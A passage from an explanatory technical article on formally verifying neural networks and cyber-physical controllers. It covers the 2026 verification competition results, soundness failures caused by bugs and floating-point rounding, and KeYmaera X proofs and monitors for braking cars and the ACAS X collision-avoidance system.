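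These percentages depend heavily on how the cases were chosen. For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, two sets of photographs, the proposers removed every picture that plain CROWN could prove robust. SuperSimple therefore proved nothing on either, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 and 139 cases out of 200. Neither figure is an estimate of how often a classifier is robust on ordinary photographs.

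### A verifier written with an AI assistant

Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software made by describing it to an AI system and letting the system write the code. Vibecheck combines many established techniques, including bound propagation, optimised slopes and exact integer programming. It also has its own branch-and-bound solver for GPUs, which its developers describe as "maybe new".

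Their result is strong evidence that an AI assistant can help produce a competitive verifier. Vibecheck earned or shared the top score on 15 of the 24 regular benchmarks, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. Bak's group also entered its older tool, nnenum, which came eleventh.

It is weaker evidence about what a beginner could do. Bak has built verifiers for years and helps organise the competition, so he knew which methods to combine and how to test them. Earlier editions had also published problems on which developers could compare a new tool's answers with those of established tools. A good competition record doesn't prove that Vibecheck's code is correct, but the same is true of hand-written verifiers.

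### Training for proofs, and the cost in accuracy

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on the training pictures. **Certified training** also reduces an upper bound on the error over the whole box around each picture. The example h suggests why this helps a verifier. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4 for h, which never exceeds 1, because it misses the cancellation between large terms. Penalising such loose bounds during training favours weights with less cancellation, for which quickly computed bounds are closer to the truth. Certified training also limits what the network can learn and forces it to ignore any detail that a change of ε could erase.

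Kaulen trained six classifiers with MTL-IBP, which combines the error under attack with an interval bound on the error. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. In the results that Ladner and colleagues give, standard accuracy is the share of pictures that the network labels correctly, and certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and for which the tool also proves local robustness.

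| Pictures and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

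CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and lorries, and ordinary classifiers have labelled more than 95% of them correctly for years. Certified training lowers that accuracy to about 84% at ε = 2/255 and to 57% at 8/255, though even the larger radius allows a change of only eight steps out of 255. A designer who wants proofs for two-thirds of the pictures at the smaller radius must therefore accept roughly three times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures.

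The tool's time limit also affects the table. α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, which at 1,000 seconds each adds up to about five weeks of computing. At ε = 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the narrower one but more than twice as many timeouts. If all the unsettled pictures were robust, the wide network's certified accuracy would be almost 75% and the narrower network's almost 73%, so the results so far don't show which network is more robust.

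For the competition, Kaulen chose 60 of these tasks, 18 of which had timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. SuperSimple also found 11 counterexamples but produced no proofs.

### What "large network" means here

The competition's image benchmarks differ a great deal in picture size, network size and permitted change:

| Benchmark | Pictures | Parameters | Permitted change | α,β-CROWN: proved / refuted / total |
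|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | 224 × 224 | 138 million | one pixel up to all 150,528 values | 18 / 0 / 18 |
| TinyImageNet | 64 × 64, 200 labels | 3.6 million | small change to every pixel | 139 / 38 / 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32, 100 labels | 2.5–3.8 million | small change to every pixel | 127 / 33 / 200 |
| Vision transformers | 32 × 32, 10 labels | 68,000–76,000 | ε = 1/255 | 123 / 0 / 200 |
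| Traffic signs | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64, 43 labels | 0.9–1.8 million | ε from 1 to 15, presumably in pixel steps | 0 / 36 / 45 |

VGGNet16 is a full-size classifier for ordinary photographs, but its 138 million parameters are a weaker guide to the difficulty of these proofs than they seem. The result covers 18 specifications, and in some of them only a single pixel may change, so few ReLUs are likely to switch. Ladner and colleagues report how many pixels may change but not by how much.

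Transformers, the type of network behind most current AI systems, are harder to verify because they contain operations other than ReLUs. The two transformers in the competition are tiny, with two or three layers, and label only about 60% of pictures correctly. The proposers had removed the pictures that were easy to prove and those for which a strong attack found a counterexample. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the remaining 200 cases, all for changes of a single pixel step.

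No tool proved any of the traffic-sign cases. The networks in these cases limit weights to +1 and −1 in most layers, which makes them small and fast enough for a car. The most accurate one labels 96% of German signs correctly on ordinary test pictures, but failures were easy to find on images close to those pictures.

Memory is another obstacle to verifying larger networks. Duong's *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* presents CoVeNN, which breaks a verification problem into smaller ones. It proves that the first part of a network keeps its outputs within some set, then assumes that set as the input range of the next part. If the sets are too loose, the proof fails, so CoVeNN refines them repeatedly. On 7 networks and 140 specifications, it proved nearly seven times as many properties as leading verifiers.

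### Does a small box mean "the same picture"?

People who ask for a robust classifier usually want it to recognise the same object in slightly different conditions. A box of pixel values is a poor model of those conditions. If a slight turn of the camera shifts the picture by one pixel, values along a sharp edge may change from black to white, which puts the new picture far outside any box in the tables above. The boxes also include speckled patterns that no camera would produce. Cordeiro and colleagues therefore class local robustness as a geometric property, one that doesn't depend on what the picture means.

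The proofs are still useful against an attacker who can alter pixel values directly, and a counterexample inside such a tiny box is a clear sign of a fault. For most other purposes, the objection applies to boxes of any size, because a larger box adds more noise patterns but doesn't represent the changes that cameras produce.

One reply is to derive the region from a physical change, as the MetaRoom benchmark does for indoor scenes with 20 labels. Its developers move a virtual camera forwards or turn it sideways within a dense three-dimensional map of a room, and record the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes. α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 93 of the 100 cases and found counterexamples in 6. Every real view within the movement lies inside the recorded ranges, so a proof holds for the whole movement, but a counterexample may combine pixel values that never occur together in one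 view. The movements are also tiny. The benchmark's description gives a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 degrees as examples.

A second approach places an image generator in front of the classifier and verifies the two as one network. The region is then a range of the generator's settings, so a small range can produce large, coordinated changes to the pixels. In one benchmark, the generator slants handwritten digits, and six tools solved all 72 cases, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. In another, the generator draws the view from a car with a vehicle ahead at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates that distance from the picture. α,β-CROWN proved that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance in 8 of 21 cases and refuted this in 12. These proofs cover only pictures the generator can draw. In the car example, they show that the two networks agree, but the picture itself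 may not show a vehicle at the chosen distance.

In the competition, specifications like these are written in a language called VNN-LIB and stored in a separate file from the network. As in an SMT query, the specification describes a counterexample. The first version of VNN-LIB could refer to only one network at a time and had no formally defined syntax. Cordeiro and colleagues note that it also needed a couple of thousand lines to express a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics.

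VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and allows non-linear constraints and several networks in one specification. Every benchmark in the regular track came with a version in the new format. A specification can now compare two networks, or the same network's outputs on two inputs. This makes it possible to state global robustness, which requires similar scores for any two similar inputs, not just for inputs close to a chosen picture x₀. The user still has to define "similar". Cordeiro and colleagues point out that there is usually no precise mathematical description of the inputs a network will receive in use, and that the usual substitute is a set of small regions around the training examples.

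## When a verifier's answer is wrong

A verifier can wrongly report that a property is proved even if its method is sound. The program that implements the method may have a bug, or rounding errors in its calculations may make a bound slightly too tight. The result may also be correct for the network in exact arithmetic but not for the network in use, which rounds its calculations and can give a different output.

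### Bugs that nobody can contradict

In the 2023 competition, Marabou returned "proved" for every case in a set of small vision transformers. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver that Marabou used. The organisers usually don't know the right answers, and they accept a "proved" unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. No participant had found one for any of these cases.

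Something similar may have happened in 2026. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales that came tenth, returned "proved" for all 200 transformer cases, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may have a method that suits these networks, but on the CIFAR-100 photographs it proved only 35 cases to α,β-CROWN's 127. The transformer result needs an independent check before anyone relies on it. The transformer benchmark may not reveal unsound tools because its proposers removed most of the cases with counterexamples, according to the benchmark description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce.

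SobolBox also received credit for 204 proofs under the rules. It samples a network's outputs, searches for the most extreme ones, and returns "proved" if none of those it finds violates the specification. These verdicts mean only that the search failed to find a violation, and SobolBox's developer acknowledges that they are unsound.

### Tests with known answers

Running verifiers on specifications known to be false can catch false proofs. Most false specifications don't work, because a verifier's initial attack finds the counterexample and the proof never starts. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to mislabel one chosen input in a box of inputs by a narrow margin and to resist attacks everywhere else. They discarded cases where a stronger attack still found the counterexample. Their benchmark, SoundnessBench, has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, and it exposed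 bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

Every specification in the 2025 competition version was false, so Kaulen and colleagues treated any "proved" result as a likely bug. The 2026 version apparently also includes true specifications, since five tools each proved 14 of its 60 cases. Mixing true and false specifications stops developers from assuming that the answer is always "violated".

Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, uses the kind of logic puzzle that Katz and colleagues used to show that verification is NP-complete. Each of its 100 networks has one hidden layer and encodes a puzzle. Fifty of the puzzles have a solution and fifty don't, so the benchmark can reveal both false proofs and false claims of a violation. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, got all 100 right in 2026. This is good evidence that they are reliable on simple ReLU networks, but it isn't evidence about transformers.

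### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

The organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools for wrong or unsupported answers in the regular track:

| Tool | Penalised answers | Where most of them occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | sentence classifier (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | sentence classifier (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | sentence classifier (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU (14) |
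| ACT | 10 | slanted digits (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | generated road pictures (2) |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench (1) |

These totals include missing counterexamples as well as incorrect results, so they don't show how many proofs were false. Agate's developer, David Shriver, blames a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples for submission. The figures are consistent with his explanation, since the best tools found 662 counterexamples for the sentence classifier, while Agate received 661 penalties there and credit for none. The totals don't show which kind of error NeuralSAT and nnenum made. NeuralSAT would have finished third if it had answered "unknown" in the 94 cases where it was penalized. A tool without penalties may also have returned false proofs that nobody refuted.

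In 2026, the organisers changed how they check counterexamples. Before then, they accepted counterexamples that exceeded the specification's limits by up to a fixed tolerance, which could make a true property look false. For example, Bollig's maximum network never outputs more than 1 if both inputs are between 0 and 1. With a tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could submit the inputs (1.00005, 0), which give an output of 1.00005. The organisers could then have had to accept both this "counterexample" and another tool's correct proof.

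Under the new rule, the input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed software version and ignore the output the tool reported. If the output meets the conditions for a violation only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the result to reject another tool's proof. As Ladner and colleagues acknowledge, the organisers' own run also involves rounding, so a borderline counterexample may be valid on one machine and invalid on another.

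### Rounding inside the verifier

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. With three decimal digits, 1/3 becomes 0.333, which is too low to serve as an upper bound. To avoid this error, a verifier can round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, which gives bounds of 0.333 and 0.334 for 1/3.

Verifiers that rely on optimisation solvers are harder to protect from numerical errors, because the solver may also take numerical shortcuts. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) ran eight verifiers on a network that an earlier team had designed to trigger such errors. Three of them, MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, returned false proofs.

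### Rounding in the network itself

Rounding bounds outwards protects a proof about exact arithmetic, but the deployed network doesn't compute exactly. Suppose part of a network computes

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³.

The exact value of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 1. The common 64-bit format keeps 53 significant binary digits, so just above 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵) it can represent only even numbers. A computer working from left to right rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³, subtracts 2⁵³ and gets 0, but it gets 1 if it computes 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1.

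If the specification requires a result of at least 0.5, a verifier that bounds the exact value can correctly prove that this value meets the requirement, but a computer that adds from left to right will violate it. Outward rounding helps only if the verifier adds in a suitable order. If it adds from left to right, it bounds the first sum between 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2 and the result between 0 and 2, which covers both possible outputs. If it cancels the large numbers first, no step needs rounding, so both bounds are exactly 1 and exclude the computer's output of 0.

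The order of addition can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. Parallel processors may also change it between runs. Precision affects the result too. Computed from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in the 32-bit format and 1 in the 64-bit format.

Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is **theoretically sound** if what it proves holds for the network's exact mathematical function, and **practically sound** if it holds for every output the deployed network can produce. They proved that common bounding methods, including those behind CROWN, can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

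Szász and colleagues also tested the eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 MNIST test images. They built five versions of a digit classifier to behave differently in use from what was verified. They tested each configuration on four of the five, because the choice between two of them depended on the verifier's precision. All ten configurations failed on two of their four networks and passed on the easiest. On the remaining one, six failed and four passed. Szász and colleagues attribute the four passes to luck, because nothing in those methods guarantees a pass. None of the eight verifiers was therefore practically sound. One network on which all ten configurations failed never behaved differently from what was verified in the eight environments the team tried, so the failures on that network concern a possible order of addition that the team didn't observe.

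A bounding method can be practically sound if the deployed network always adds in the same order and the verifier copies its order, precision and rounding. When the order is unknown, the verifier has to find the one that gives the most extreme result, and Szász and colleagues suspect this is NP-hard. They mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative. It stores every number as a multiple of one fixed step, which makes it possible to limit the rounding error in advance.

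### Checking the proof instead of trusting the tool

One remedy is to have the verifier output a proof certificate. Take the network that computes |x| and the property that its output y stays below 1.5 for x between −1 and 1. A certificate could split on the first ReLU:

- If it is on, y = x. A counterexample would need x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 1.5, so 1.5 ≤ 1.
- If it is off, y = −x. A counterexample would need −x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 1.5, so again 1.5 ≤ 1.

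The verifier has to find a useful split and the right inequalities to combine, while the checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every input and that each ends in a contradiction. If the checker is correct and calculates exactly, a valid certificate from Marabou rules out a false proof caused by a bug or rounding error in Marabou. The certificate doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network, because its inequalities describe exact arithmetic.

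Certificates can also become very large, because every case needs its own contradiction. Zhou and colleagues point out that proof production is tied to a particular verifier and can't be used to test most others. The competition doesn't yet require certificates for proofs, though Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal.

### A certifier with its own proof

Another remedy is to use a method simple enough for a theorem prover to prove the tool itself correct, as researchers have also done for plan validators. Tobler and colleagues did this with a certifier based on a **Lipschitz constant**, a limit L on how fast the margin between two labels can change as the input changes. If the margin at a picture exceeds L × ε, no change of size ε can reverse it. For example, if the margin is 2, L is 5 and ε is 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.5, so the label cannot change.

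Once L is known, this check takes milliseconds per picture. But L must hold for every input, so the check is cruder than a search around one picture and rejects some robust pictures. The certifier uses exact fractions to avoid rounding, but this makes computing L prohibitively slow for larger networks. It also measures distance differently from the boxes in the competition. On MNIST, its ε = 0.3 allows a change of 0.3 to one pixel or about 0.01 to each of the 784 pixels.

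The proof of correctness assumes that the network uses exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for cases in which rounding makes the certifier wrong. For each of three image classifiers, Murray found inputs that were certified as robust even though the 32-bit network gave a different label to an input between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ away. At the usual distances, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search among ordinary 8-bit pictures found no such errors. This suggests that rounding rarely matters for normally trained networks of this kind, although the search could have missed some cases.

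The results were worse for networks that Murray had deliberately altered. The search refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates on MNIST, 204 on a set of clothing pictures (2.5%) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%). The alterations reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably not have exposed them.

Murray's own certifier requires the margin to exceed L × ε plus a bound on the effect of rounding anywhere within ε of the picture. If rounding could reduce the margin in the example by a further 0.1, the picture would need a margin above 1.6 and would still pass. The certifier rejected every certificate that the search had refuted, and took only milliseconds per picture without a graphics processor. It lost few certificates for correctly labelled pictures except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment recovered most of those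 lost.

This certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and its guarantee assumes that the computer rounds in the standard way. The theorem prover Rocq checked the theory, but a separate Python program that has not been proved correct issues the certificates. Murray developed both with the AI assistants Claude Code and ChatGPT. The use of AI is less of a concern for the theory, because Rocq checks each step no matter who wrote it, though a person still has to check that the theorems express the intended claims.

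### Verifying the code

Verifying the program that computes the network would cover rounding directly. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, illustrate this with SoftSign, the activation function x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, its output never falls as x rises. In the 32-bit format, the input 15 gives 0.9375, but an input about 0.000003 higher gives 0.93749994, because rounding raises the denominator by proportionally more than the numerator. A verifier that works on the C code can find this violation, whereas one that assumes exact arithmetic would prove that none exists.

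Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0 to measure how well software verifiers handle neural network code. It contains 912 C programs, from single mathematical functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters, all with known answers. On average, eight leading software verifiers returned the correct verdict for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and none for the rest. About one in five of the verdicts they returned was therefore wrong.

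The verifiers couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time, and they lacked full support for C's standard mathematical functions. Supplying explicit code for those functions barely improved the results. Most of the tools improved dramatically between 2023 and 2024, after the release of the first version of the benchmark, but the second version has had a more moderate effect so far. The largest image classifier in the 2026 competition has about 800 times as many parameters as the largest networks in the second version.

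## Proving a controller safe by logic: KeYmaera X

KeYmaera X, a theorem prover from Carnegie Mellon University, can prove that a controller and the physical system it controls stay safe for an unlimited time. It treats the two as one closed loop because each command affects the measurements that the controller receives next. For the same reason, a proof about a single output can't show that a car never passes its stopping point. Researchers used KeYmaera X's predecessor, KeYmaera, on lifts, surgical robots and lane controllers for motorway traffic, according to *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012).

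### Programs that contain differential equations

The user describes the closed loop as a **hybrid program**, which combines ordinary program steps with differential equations. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, list seven kinds of statement:

| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | gives x the value of e |
| x := \* | gives x any real number |
| ?Q | continues if Q is true, otherwise abandons the run |
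| α; β | runs α, then β |
| α ∪ β | runs either α or β |
| α\* | repeats α any number of times, including none |
| x′ = e & Q | lets x change at rate e for any length of time while Q stays true |

Their example is a water tank with level x and maximum level m. At least every ε seconds, a controller chooses the flow f into or out of the tank:

f := \*; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε)

The test keeps the flow within limits. A clock t then starts, and the water flows until the next decision:

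t := 0; {t′ = 1, x′ = f & t ≤ ε ∧ x ≥ 0}

The whole program repeats these two parts any number of times, and the clock forces a new decision after at most ε seconds. In that time the level can rise by at most ε × (m − x)/ε = m − x, so the tank can't overflow.

**Differential dynamic logic** is a notation for claims about such programs. The formula [α]φ means that φ is true after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that φ is true after at least one. The specification for the tank is

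0 ≤ x ≤ m ∧ ε > 0 → [tank] 0 ≤ x ≤ m,

where "tank" stands for the program above. A run may end after any number of repetitions and at any point while the water flows, so "after every run" covers every moment.

Under this definition, if a test can never succeed, no run gets past it, so every claim about what happens afterwards is true. A model that gets stuck can therefore count as safe, and modellers have to make sure that the controller always has a permitted action.

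### Invariants and the trusted core

A loop may repeat forever, so the prover can't follow it step by step. The proof needs an **invariant**, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. *The KeYmaera X Proof IDE* (2017) gives a small example in which a number x starts above 0. Each repetition either subtracts 1 from x, provided x is above 1, or lets x change at a rate v that is never negative. The invariant x > 0 is used to prove that x never becomes negative.

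The proof shows that the invariant holds at the start, that each repetition preserves it, and that it implies the claim. To show that a repetition preserves the invariant, the prover considers the two choices separately. For the subtraction, the test supplies the assumption x > 1 and the assignment replaces x by x − 1, so the prover only has to show that x > 1 implies x − 1 > 0. In the other case x never falls, so the invariant still holds.

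Some differential equations have solutions that the prover can use directly, but many have no solution with a convenient formula. For these, the prover can use a **differential invariant**, a property proved from rates of change alone. For example, if p starts no larger than q and never grows faster than q, then p ≤ q stays true.

Fulton and Platzer point out in *Safe AI for CPS* that no algorithm can settle every question of this kind. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes.) KeYmaera X therefore isn't complete, and its users often have to supply part of the proof. The prover also includes programs that search for invariants, and scripts that automate common proof steps. These lie outside the trusted core, which has under 2,000 lines of code, according to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019).

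KeYmaera X relies on Mathematica or Z3, which are outside its core, for real arithmetic, so a bug in either could still lead to a false proof. Arithmetic procedures that output checkable proofs exist, but they work only for problems with few variables. The precautions are worthwhile because errors in this field are not rare. *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (2022) reports that many of the techniques it uses had predecessors that turned out to be unsound.

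### The braking car

A car at position x with speed v must not pass a point m. At least every ε seconds, its controller either accelerates at rate A or brakes at rate B. The closed loop is

(((?G; a := A) ∪ a := −B); t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε})\*

G, which must be worked out during the proof, is the condition under which the controller may accelerate. The controller may brake at any time, so it always has a permitted action. The condition v ≥ 0 prevents a braking car from rolling backwards.

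The property x ≤ m is not an invariant. A car that is 1 metre short of m and moving at 10 metres per second satisfies it, but will soon violate it. The invariant also has to involve the speed. A car that brakes at rate B from speed v needs v²/(2B) metres to stop, and this distance must fit into the m − x metres that remain:

v² ≤ 2B(m − x).

The specification assumes that the invariant holds at the start, that B is positive and that A isn't negative. Since v² is never negative, the invariant implies x ≤ m. The remaining step is to show that both actions preserve the invariant.

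Comparing rates of change proves the braking case. The speed changes at rate −B, so v² changes at rate −2Bv. The position changes at rate v, so 2B(m − x) also changes at rate −2Bv. Because both fall at the same rate, v² can't overtake 2B(m − x).

Acceleration can break the invariant, because the speed rises while the remaining distance shrinks. After t seconds the speed is v + At and the car has travelled vt + At²/2 metres, so the invariant requires

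(v + At)² ≤ 2B(m − x − vt − At²/2).

Multiplying out and collecting the terms that contain t gives

v² + (A + B)(At² + 2tv) ≤ 2B(m − x).

The left side grows with t, and the controller decides again after at most ε seconds. If the inequality holds for t = ε, it holds for the whole interval. The condition G is therefore

2B(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + B)(Aε² + 2εv).

With v = 10 m/s, B = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, the right side is 100 + 7 × 2.02 = 114.14, so the car may accelerate only if at least 11.4 metres remain. In a tenth of a second it would cover 1.01 metres and reach 10.2 m/s, and it would then need another 10.4 metres to stop. If it brakes at once, it needs 10 metres. If the controller decided only once a second, the car would need at least 25.4 metres remaining before it could accelerate.

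The proof covers every controller that brakes when G is false, whatever it chooses the rest of the time. A controller that always brakes is also safe, although the car might never get near m. A passenger would also want the car to arrive eventually, but that needs a second specification because x ≤ m doesn't require it.

In Fulton and Platzer's version of this car, a disturbance such as a slope or a gust of wind can change the acceleration by a limited amount. If it can add as much as 1 m/s², the car might accelerate at 3 m/s² and brake at only 4 m/s², and the required distance rises from 11.4 to 14.3 metres. Fulton and Platzer argue that the proof must cover every disturbance within the limits, even unlikely ones, because an event with a probability of 5% may well happen during a long drive.

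### Safe advice for pilots: ACAS X

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system for large aircraft, developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration. It is related to ACAS Xu, the system for unmanned aircraft whose networks Reluplex analysed, but it gives only vertical advice, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It looks this advice up in a table of scores. The table defines about 29 million regions between its stored points, too many to write out as a hybrid program.

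In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore left the table out of the proof. For each advisory, they worked out a **safe region** of positions and speeds in which following the advisory prevents a collision, and they proved these regions correct in KeYmaera X. They then compared the table with the regions. The same regions can be used to check later versions of the table.

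In the model, a collision means the intruder comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Both aircraft fly straight when viewed from above, and the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed. The pilot may accelerate up or down within a limit before starting to follow an advisory, which must happen within a given delay, typically 5 seconds. The pilot then accelerates vertically at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed. Each repetition of the hybrid program either keeps the old advisory or picks a new one whose safe region contains the intruder. The pilot then chooses an acceleration, and both aircraft fly on.

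Suppose an aircraft in level flight receives advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, and the pilot reacts at once but no more strongly than required. The aircraft reaches the advised rate after about 3.1 seconds, having climbed 39 feet, and has climbed 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds. Every other way of following the advice keeps it at least as high. An intruder in level flight at the same altitude is therefore in the safe region if it stays more than 500 feet away horizontally for those 5.6 seconds. A slower reaction makes the safe region smaller.

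Jeannin and colleagues described each region with two formulas, which they proved equivalent. The first quantifies over every future moment and suits the proof. The second divides the region's boundary into parabolic and straight segments, so it is quick to check at a given point. Some of the arithmetic still involved 18 variables, and simplifying it took most of the effort.

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues used the older KeYmaera for an earlier comparison, which covered about 648 billion table points. They counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advisory fell outside its safe region but another advisory would have been inside. With a reaction time of 3 seconds, 15.2 billion points (2.3%) were counterexamples. The other 97.7% were not all safe, because they included points where the aircraft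 were already too close for any advisory to meet the proved conditions.

In one counterexample, the aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder that is 4,000 feet away, 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. If both continued, they would pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. The table's advisory is "do not climb". If the pilot obeys at once and levels off, the intruder passes only 67 feet below the aircraft about 20 seconds later. Jeannin and colleagues traced the fault mainly to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing in the table, which the ACAS X developers then began improving. The developers also found a similar fault independently, through simulation.

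Many other counterexamples were less serious. ACAS X often starts with mild advice, to avoid disturbing pilots, and strengthens it if the danger grows, but the 2015 analysis assumed that the pilot follows the first advisory forever. After the developers objected, Jeannin and colleagues defined an advisory as "safeable" if it is safe or later advisories can still make it safe. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations.

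In one of the remaining cases, both aircraft are descending, with the intruder 300 feet higher, 1,500 feet away and approaching slowly. The table advises the pilot to maintain the descent. If the pilot needs 5 seconds to react and can follow a second advisory only after 7 seconds, neither the strongest climb nor the strongest descent available at that point avoids a collision. A first advisory of "Climb at 1,500 feet per minute" would have avoided it.

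None of this proves that ACAS X itself prevents collisions. Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test, not a verification, because it covers only the points stored in the table. Between those points, ACAS X interpolates and can select an advisory that isn't the best one at any of the surrounding points. The comparison also assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, and a single intruder that never turns. But some counterexamples may be false alarms, since the regions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) later used hybrid games, in which different players make the choices.

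### Monitors for the controller and the physics

Jeannin and colleagues also suggested checking each advisory in flight and replacing it if it falls outside its safe region. ModelPlex, a method built into KeYmaera X, generates such checks automatically. It takes a proved model and derives an arithmetic condition on two successive states of the real system. If the condition is true, the model has at least one run from the first state to the second. A formula of the form ⟨α⟩φ expresses that such a run exists. ModelPlex also proves that the condition is correct.

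A **controller monitor** checks commands. For the braking car, it always accepts −B, but accepts A only if G is true. At 10 m/s with 11 metres left, it would reject a command to accelerate, and the system would brake instead. The program that issues the commands can be arbitrarily complicated, because the safety argument relies only on the monitor and the fallback.

A **model monitor** also checks that the car's motion fits the model. After braking from 10 m/s for a tenth of a second, the car should be moving at 9.5 m/s and have travelled 0.975 metres. If the model allows a disturbance of 1 m/s² either way, any speed from 9.4 to 9.6 m/s can fit, but 9.8 m/s can't. Someone still has to turn both monitors into software without introducing errors. Fulton and Platzer mention a tool called VeriPhy, which translates the monitors into machine code and proves the result correct.

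Monitors can also protect a controller while it learns. In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions earn the most reward by trying them out, and some of them may be dangerous. In Fulton and Platzer's method, Justified Speculative Control, the learner may choose only actions that the controller monitor accepts, as long as the model monitor detects no mismatch between the real physics and the model. If the equations of motion are accurate, the system never enters an unsafe state during or after training.

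### Proving that a neural network needs no correction

A monitor that often overrides a neural network can make the ride uncomfortable, and the network's designers may want to know before deployment whether it will ever happen. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turn the controller monitor into a specification for the network:

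invariant → controller monitor.

If a neural network verifier proves that the network outputs a command the monitor would accept in every state where the invariant holds, the closed loop is safe for an unlimited time. This is because the system starts in a state that satisfies the invariant, the network's command is one that the model allows, and the existing proof shows that every such command leads to another such state. The verifier has to examine only a single decision and does not need to simulate the car.

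The main example is a cruise control that must not hit the car in front. A network reads the distance and relative speed and chooses an acceleration. The model always permits full braking, and it permits gentler braking or acceleration when distance and speed meet certain conditions. Within these limits, the network can learn to save energy or avoid falling behind.

Most network verifiers can't handle this specification directly because they accept only linear constraints, and it contains terms such as v². Teuber and colleagues built a method called Mosaic that splits the problem into simpler parts, replaces the nonlinear constraints with linear approximations and passes the parts to an existing verifier. For speeds between 9 and 10, for example, v² always lies between 19v − 90.25 and 19v − 90. If the verifier finds a violation, Mosaic uses exact arithmetic to check whether it is real or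 only a result of the approximation. The method is sound and complete for polynomial constraints on piecewise linear networks, such as ReLU networks.

Teuber and colleagues' tool, N³V, handles ReLU networks. They tested it on cruise control, airborne collision avoidance and steering under uncertainty. In a standard benchmark on vertical collision avoidance, they proved some scenarios safe for an unlimited time, and in unsafe scenarios they listed every region that contained counterexamples. The usual way to analyse a network in a closed loop is to compute the reachable states, but the leading tools for this couldn't provide such guarantees because of their approximation errors.

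A proof of this kind makes the controller monitor unnecessary, at least if rounding doesn't change the network's commands. The model monitor is still needed, because the new proof relies on the same equations of motion as the original one.

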